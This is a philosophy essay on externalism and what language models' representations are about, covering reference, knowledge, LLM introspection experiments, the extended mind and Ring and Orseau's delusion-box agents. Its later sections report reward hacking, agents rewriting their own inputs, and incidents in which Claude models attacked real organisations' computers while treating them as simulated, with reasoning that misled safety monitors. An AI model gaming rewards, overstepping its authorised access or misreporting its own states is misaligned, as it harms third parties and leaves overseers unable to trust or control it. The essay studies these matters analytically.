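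Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that not every effect represents its cause. They also raise a problem about names like Muhammad, which millions of men share. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model learned about the name, then the model's words would refer to the boxer even when it gives a customer named Muhammad his credit score. This would follow only if the training texts as a whole determined what every use of the name refers to. One could say instead that reference depends on the source of the information used on a given occasion, and the information in the customer's file comes from the customer.

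Rhee accepts that history can connect a model's word with a thing, but proposes that reference also requires a *referential profile*. This is an organised set of ways to describe a thing, distinguish it from others, correct mistakes about it and keep talking about it. Nobody uses the whole profile at once. In a physics lesson, one student may picture a diagram while another follows the algebra, and both can be thinking about the same quantities. Rhee argues that a model could acquire profiles only from relations that recur across many texts, and that the context would then activate the relevant part.

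The two Twin Earth models have identical profiles for "water" because their weights are identical, yet they refer to different liquids, so a profile cannot replace a history. A history alone also seems insufficient. A program that prints random entries from a telephone directory prints names whose histories lead back to real people, but few people would say that it is talking about anyone. Søgaard also combines the two, suggesting that a model's internal structure is the more natural basis for concepts of colour, and chains of communication for names.

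### States that include what they are about

On the views described so far, content *depends* on things outside the thinker. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that certain states, such as knowing or seeing, include the thing or fact they concern.

People can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris only if it is, although they can believe it either way. Philosophers have often treated knowing as a combination of believing, which is mental, and further conditions that usually aren't, such as truth. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that knowing is a mental state in its own right. One of his reasons is that knowledge explains actions that true belief does not. For example, a burglar spends all night searching a house, at great risk, because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had believed this only because someone wrongly told him the diamond was under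 the bed, his belief would still have been true, but he would probably have given up after looking there.

On Williamson's view, two people with identical brains can be in different mental states, because one of them knows something that the other only believes. This does not make the fact a *constituent* of knowing, just as a woman cannot be a widow unless her husband has died, but he is not part of her. Williamson takes what people know to be true propositions, so he does not treat a tower as part of the state of knowing where it is.

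John McDowell comes closer to doing so. Suppose someone looks at a cat and thinks "that cat is asleep". McDowell holds that this thought could not exist without the cat. Someone who hallucinated a cat might seem to themselves to have such a thought, but they would not have one. He also denies that seeing and hallucinating involve the same mental state and differ only in its external cause. In his view, someone who sees that the cat is asleep perceives the fact itself, while someone who hallucinates only seems to.

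*Naive realists*, including M. G. F. Martin and John Campbell, hold that seeing a cup is a relation between a person and the cup, and that the cup and its colour are constituents of the experience. They can therefore reject Moore's premise that people who see and people who hallucinate are aware of the same kind of thing.

On these views, an external thing or fact can be internal in the *constituent* sense alone. It stays outside the person, and being a constituent of a mental state does not make it mental. Similarly, a marriage is a legal relation with two people as constituents, but neither person is a legal relation. A cup that someone sees is also not *dependent* on the experience, since it remains when the person looks away.

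### Splitting the state in two

An internalist will reply that these states consist of an inner part and an outer condition. Suppose a surgeon stimulates someone's brain into exactly the state it would be in if they were seeing a cup. It will presumably seem to them that there is a cup. The same brain state occurs when they really see one, so the internalist concludes that the brain state accounts for the experience in both cases and that the cup is only its cause.

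Naive realists answer that two states can differ in kind even if nobody can tell them apart from the inside, as a lemon differs from a bar of soap that looks just like one. They still have to say what a hallucination is. Martin says that, in the hardest cases, we can say only that the person cannot, by reflecting, tell it apart from seeing. Critics find this inadequate, since something about the hallucination presumably explains why the person cannot tell.

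Williamson has a separate argument against splitting knowledge in this way. Suppose that a person knew something exactly when an inner condition *I* and an outer condition *E* both held, so that knowing was *I* ∧ *E*. We could then take *I* from one case of knowing and *E* from another, and the result would have to be a third case of knowing. His counterexample goes roughly like this:

1. Smith and Brown both tell you that an election was rigged, as it was. Smith is trustworthy and Brown is not. You trust only Smith, so you know that it was rigged.
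2. This time Brown is trustworthy and Smith is not. You trust only Brown, so again you know.
3. Your inner state is the same as in the first case, and everything outside you is the same as in the second. You trust only Smith, who is not trustworthy, so you do not know.

The internal condition *I* holds in the third case because it holds in the first, and the external condition *E* holds because it holds in the second. If knowing were *I* ∧ *E*, you would know in the third case, but you do not. Williamson's argument still allows an internalist to say that knowing is an inner state in the right *relation* to the world, such as a belief that came from a trustworthy source. Philosophers have spent decades looking for the right relation without agreeing on one. Even if they found it, only the inner state would be inside the person, not the election.

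### Whether a network could be in such a state

Williamson's example applies to a model that searches two news sites and relies on only one. Whether the model has learned that the election was rigged or has merely produced a lucky answer depends on whether that site is reliable, and inspecting the weights will not settle this. Similarly, if a model knew that Elizabeth II was the British monarch, it stopped knowing this when she died, even though its weights did not change.

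Current models may not know anything in the full sense, since knowing presumably requires believing, and Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that the evidence settles whether models have beliefs.

McDowell's example of the cat requires perception, which a text-only model does not have. Chalmers suggests that a being with only words as input could at most borrow someone else's "that". If a user writes "That person is hungry", the model can reply about "that person", but only the user can see them.

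A robot whose camera follows a cup around a table is a better candidate. Its tracking is a relation to the cup that ends if someone takes the cup away. If we count this relation as a state of the robot, the cup is a constituent of that state. However, naive realists are describing conscious experience, and a robot without any would track the cup without seeing it in their sense. Engineers who examined the robot's activations would find only what happens inside the robot, so they would have to look at the table to find out whether there was a cup.

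## When the thing represented is part of the system

A language model can represent things inside itself, such as its own activations, as well as external things like the Eiffel Tower. The question is whether representing the internal things makes them internal. The most likely candidates for things made internal this way are facts about the system itself, facts that a representation brings about, records that a system keeps outside itself, and goals that concern the system's own inputs.

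### Reports on a system's own states

The fact that a network has 64 layers is internal to the network because it is about the network's parts, whether or not the network represents it. An engineer who learns the number of layers represents the same fact, but that doesn't make it internal to the engineer. A model can even describe its own parts correctly without basing the description on them. For example, it may call itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to.

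Facts about a model's momentary activations are a better test, because no training text could have described them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first published in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector that stands for dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model answered. In control trials, Lindsey added no vector.

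A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and said that it detected a thought *before* mentioning the word. Otherwise it could have worked out the concept by reading its own reply. Across the 50 words tested, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials, it never claimed to detect a thought.

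Lindsey tested whether the added vector simply pushed the model towards saying "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model did not say "yes" any more often. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), however, injections made small models lean towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or an unrelated matter, so a "yes" from one of these models is not evidence that it detected anything.

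In some of Lindsey's failed trials, the model's report did not match its internal state. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected state was affecting the reply even though the model denied detecting it. After a strong injection of "dust", the model said that there was a speck of dust, as if its own state were something in front of it.

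Lindsey also made models begin an answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own. Lindsey had put the word there in both cases, so the model's account of its own behaviour was right only in the first.

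Later work suggests why a model may deny a state it is in. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected vectors in Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, to two groups of components. One group produces the answer "no" by default, and the other suppresses the first when a vector is injected. Removing a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The injections were equally strong in both conditions, but the model had become readier to report them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that adding a document about introspection to the prompt lowered the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion weights from 75.2% to 37.9%, but raised that of a Qwen model.

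A model can fail almost completely to report a state that its activations represent. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) took a vector that earlier researchers had linked to pain, added it to the activations of Llama and Qwen models while they did neutral tasks, and asked them what had changed. The largest, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials. Yet a probe could distinguish pain from sadness in the models' activations with 98% to 100% accuracy. The vector also affected what the models did. When the Qwen model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain vector and in at most 29% with a vector for sadness.

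The vector probably has little to do with pain as people feel it. When Ferrara asked a steered model to complete "I feel:", it often wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but never words for physical pain. However, the experiment does not depend on whether "pain" is the right label. The models were in a state that researchers could identify and that changed their choices, but they did not report it. After some extra training, the smaller models reported it correctly on every new task, so the information had already been available to them.

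In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal state with its reports of that state during training. They gave the model OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked it which one they had altered. Early in training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of this stage of training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%, though the model's accuracy was only 37.7% when they made the change at a slightly later layer. The alteration was inside the model throughout, even when the model's answers were no better than chance.

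Even a correct report may not be about what it appears to describe. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a third possible answer, the models could not reliably tell altered text from altered activations. Their reports may mean only that something is unusual. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large would often be right, but few people would say that it was examining its own thoughts.

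Models also guess at their own states from outside evidence, as people sometimes do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an example involving *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, and a model told to write a "factual" one reported a low temperature, whatever the actual setting. Another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

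When a system represents something, the fact that it is representing that thing is internal to it. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while "thinking about" something unrelated, such as aquariums, and their activations moved towards the vector for aquariums. That the models were representing aquariums was then a fact about them, and it existed only because of the representation. Similarly, a system that represents itself as representing something cannot be wrong about doing so. But these facts depend on representing because they are cases of it, and the aquariums themselves remain external to the model.

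### Predictions that come true because someone makes them

Suppose a widely used language model predicts that a healthy bank will fail on Friday. Customers hurry to withdraw their money, and on Friday the bank fails. It would have stayed open if the model had predicted that it was safe, so either prediction would have come true.

The prediction caused the bank's failure, but the failure doesn't consist in being represented, so it isn't internal in the *dependent* sense. It can seem internal, since it happened only because something represented it, but "only because" can introduce either a cause or what a thing's existence consists in. Moore's grey star lasted only as long as he was seeing it, whereas the bank stays closed even if everyone forgets the prediction and the model's owners delete the model.

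Predictions can also make themselves false. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and sends thousands of drivers there, the road will be jammed. The app's prediction caused the jam, just as the other prediction caused the bank's failure. But the app represented the road as clear, so a representation doesn't have to contain what it causes.

Language models make self-fulfilling predictions whenever they write. At each step, a program picks one of the words the model has rated likely and adds it to the text, so giving "Paris" a high probability helps make "Paris" the next word. The same prediction has no such effect during training, when somebody has already written the next word. When the model is writing, the program also feeds each new word back to it, so the word does end up inside the system. The word is there because the program fed it in, and the program feeds in a user's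 words the same way, without the model having predicted them.

Money is a harder case because, unlike the bank's failure, a banknote's value depends on representation. The note is worth ten pounds only as long as people treat it as worth ten pounds. But its value depends on what a great many people think. If one person or one language model stopped representing the note as worth ten pounds, it would still buy the same things, so its value is not inside any one of them.

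### Notebooks and searchable databases

A system may also use things outside its usual boundaries so heavily that they seem to become parts of it. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game *Tetris*, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape by imagining it turned, which takes about a second, or by pressing a button, which takes about a third of a second. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in someone's head should also count as thinking when part of it happens outside.

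Clark and Chalmers apply this to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. If a physical duplicate of Otto had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a different belief and gone to a different street. In Putnam's Twin Earth case, by contrast, the duplicates behave in the same way.

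Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since someone might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They say it doesn't matter that someone could steal the notebook, because a surgeon could also interfere with Inga's memory.

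In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that coupling a thing to a cognitive system does not make it part of that system. Neurons, for example, are not parts of the muscles they control. If someone always carried a rock and relied on it completely, the rock would not become part of their memory. Adams and Aizawa think that a process is cognitive because of what happens in it, and they propose that it must involve *non-derived content*, meaning content that does not come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook don't have such content, because they mean something only through the way English speakers use them. They also point out that brains process information very differently from notebooks, cameras and DVD players.

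The comparison with neurons shows that an argument from coupling alone would be invalid, but Clark and Chalmers also rely on the claim that the notebook plays the role of a memory, since it stores addresses and a rock does not. Zed Adams and Maher also deny, in *Cognitive Spread*, that the main argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy, but they require the whole system to take responsibility for what its parts represent. So the dispute is about what makes something a memory. Otto's notebook qualifies if playing the right role is enough, but not if a memory also needs non-derived content.

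A language model's nearest equivalent to the notebook is its *context window*, the text it can use to produce the next word. This includes the user's messages, any documents they provide, and what the model has already written. The model uses the context at every step, and attention gives it direct access, so the first two of Clark and Chalmers's features are largely present. The third is less secure, because the model may or may not accept what the context says, for example when a user writes that the capital of France is Rome. Researchers have designed experiments to measure whether a model's answers follow the context or the weights when the two conflict.

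Whether the fourth feature is present depends on who wrote the text. Notes that a model wrote earlier in a task resemble Otto's entries, since they are there because the model produced them. A document that a user has just pasted in is more like an open page, and Clark and Chalmers doubt that people believe the contents of such a page before they read it. The context also usually disappears when a conversation ends, which makes it more like a mental note than a lasting memory.

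The context is physically inside the system even if the extended mind thesis is false, because the computers that run the model hold the encoded text and the vectors computed from it. A philosopher who follows Adams and Aizawa could accept this and still deny that the text is part of the model's thinking.

A database that the model searches is a weaker candidate. The model may answer many questions without searching, its searches may miss the right entry, and it may check what it finds against other sources instead of accepting it. Someone else usually wrote the entries. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the Internet would probably fail several of their conditions for most people, and it probably fails them for most language models. A private file in which an AI agent records what it learns, and which it reads before every task, comes much closer to meeting them. Adams and Aizawa would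 say that even this file is only a tool, because nothing in it amounts to thinking, even though it is coupled to the model.

If Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, his notebook is part of his mind, but the museum on 53rd Street is still outside it. The notebook is a *vehicle*, something that carries content, and including it in Otto's mind does not include the thing its content is about. The duplicate who wrote "51st Street" has an extended belief that the museum is on 51st Street, even though there is no such museum there.

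The *Tetris* player is a harder case because, as Adams and Aizawa point out, the images on the screen are the blocks to be rotated, not representations of them. If rotating a block with the button is part of the player's thinking, then the block the player sees and thinks about may be part of that thinking too. Clark and Chalmers say something similar about Scrabble players who rearrange their tiles to find words. But a spectator also sees the block and represents it as fitting or not fitting, and the block is not part of the spectator's thinking. If the block does become part of the player's thinking, that is because the player uses it to solve the problem.

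### Goals about the world and goals about inputs

A goal represents how things should be. Suppose that someone wants a robot to put a cup on a table, and the robot checks its progress with a camera. Its designers might give it the goal that the cup is on the table, or the goal that the camera shows a cup on the table. The two are easy to confuse because the robot can usually achieve both by fetching the cup. They come apart if the robot can alter the camera's signal:

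| What the robot does | Where the cup is | What the camera shows | Is the goal about the cup achieved? | Is the goal about the camera achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the cup | On the table | Cup on the table | Yes | Yes |
| Alters the signal | In the cupboard | Cup on the table | No | Yes |

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this possibility using idealised agents that learn about their environment and choose the best action with unlimited computing power. Each agent may find a *delusion box*, a device that lets it rewrite its own inputs. If the environment produces the observation *o*ᵉ, the agent receives *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ), where *d* is a program the agent can choose. At first, *d* leaves observations unchanged.

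A *reinforcement-learning* agent tries to obtain as much reward as possible, and its reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its input. It can use the box to set that number permanently to 1. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects if it ignores a box that does exist. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Ignoring it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), since the agent might get the full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

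*p* > *pr* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it needs to be at most two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau's *goal-seeking* agent has a goal to achieve instead of a reward to collect. They defined the goal as a certain pattern in the agent's observations, so the agent can achieve it by programming the box to produce that pattern. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it would take ten steps to fetch the cup, but only three observations from the box to make it look as if the cup had arrived. Fetching the cup is then worth 2⁻¹⁰, and using the box is worth at least *p* × 2⁻³. The agent will use the box if *p* is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

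A *prediction-seeking* agent, which tries to predict its next input correctly, uses the box to give itself inputs that are easy to predict. Its predictions then come true, although it has learned nothing about the environment. Only a *knowledge-seeking* agent has a reason to avoid the box, because it cannot learn anything new from inputs it wrote itself.

In the agents that use the box, what the goal represents really is internal, or at least at the boundary between the agent and its environment. It is there because the designers defined success in terms of inputs. An agent can represent its own inputs without caring about them, and caring about them does not turn the cup into an input. The agent may still know that the cup is in the cupboard. Ring and Orseau note that the reinforcement-learning agent can rewrite its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else.

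*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that agents judge outcomes by using a model of the environment, not by their inputs. Such an agent would predict that altering the camera's signal leaves the cup in the cupboard, so it would fetch the cup. Its goal is about the external cup, even though the agent consults only its own model. Calling the goal internal for that reason confuses the content through which the agent thinks of the cup with the cup itself, as Twardowski warned. The agent does need an accurate model, because if it represents a pistol as a hair dryer, it may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

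Real systems often score well on a measure without achieving the result it was meant to track. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designers reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore. It soon learns to do both by driving in circles. AI developers call this *reward hacking*, and it is still a problem for the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and repeated the point in September 2026.

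Reward hacking does not show that a system has its own score as a goal. The robot may have no representation of a score, and may drive in circles simply because training reinforced movements that earned a reward. To tell whether a system is aiming at its score, researchers would have to find out what it does when the usual shortcut no longer raises the score.

### Real systems represented as simulated

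An agent with a delusion box has false inputs, but a system can also misinterpret accurate ones. Anthropic's statement about reward hacking comes from an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

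Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that the models' statements did not justify such strong claims about their beliefs. One model repeatedly said it was in a simulation, but when researchers showed fresh copies of it the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the evidence came from real systems. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Its statements may not have accurately reflected its inner state, or it may have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

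Another model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a complete copy. The model stopped when it eventually realised its mistake. A third recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

The computers belonged to real organisations, however the models represented them. Telling a model that something is simulated does not make it so, even if the model sincerely believes it and another system agrees. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, and found that they would have missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real computers were involved.
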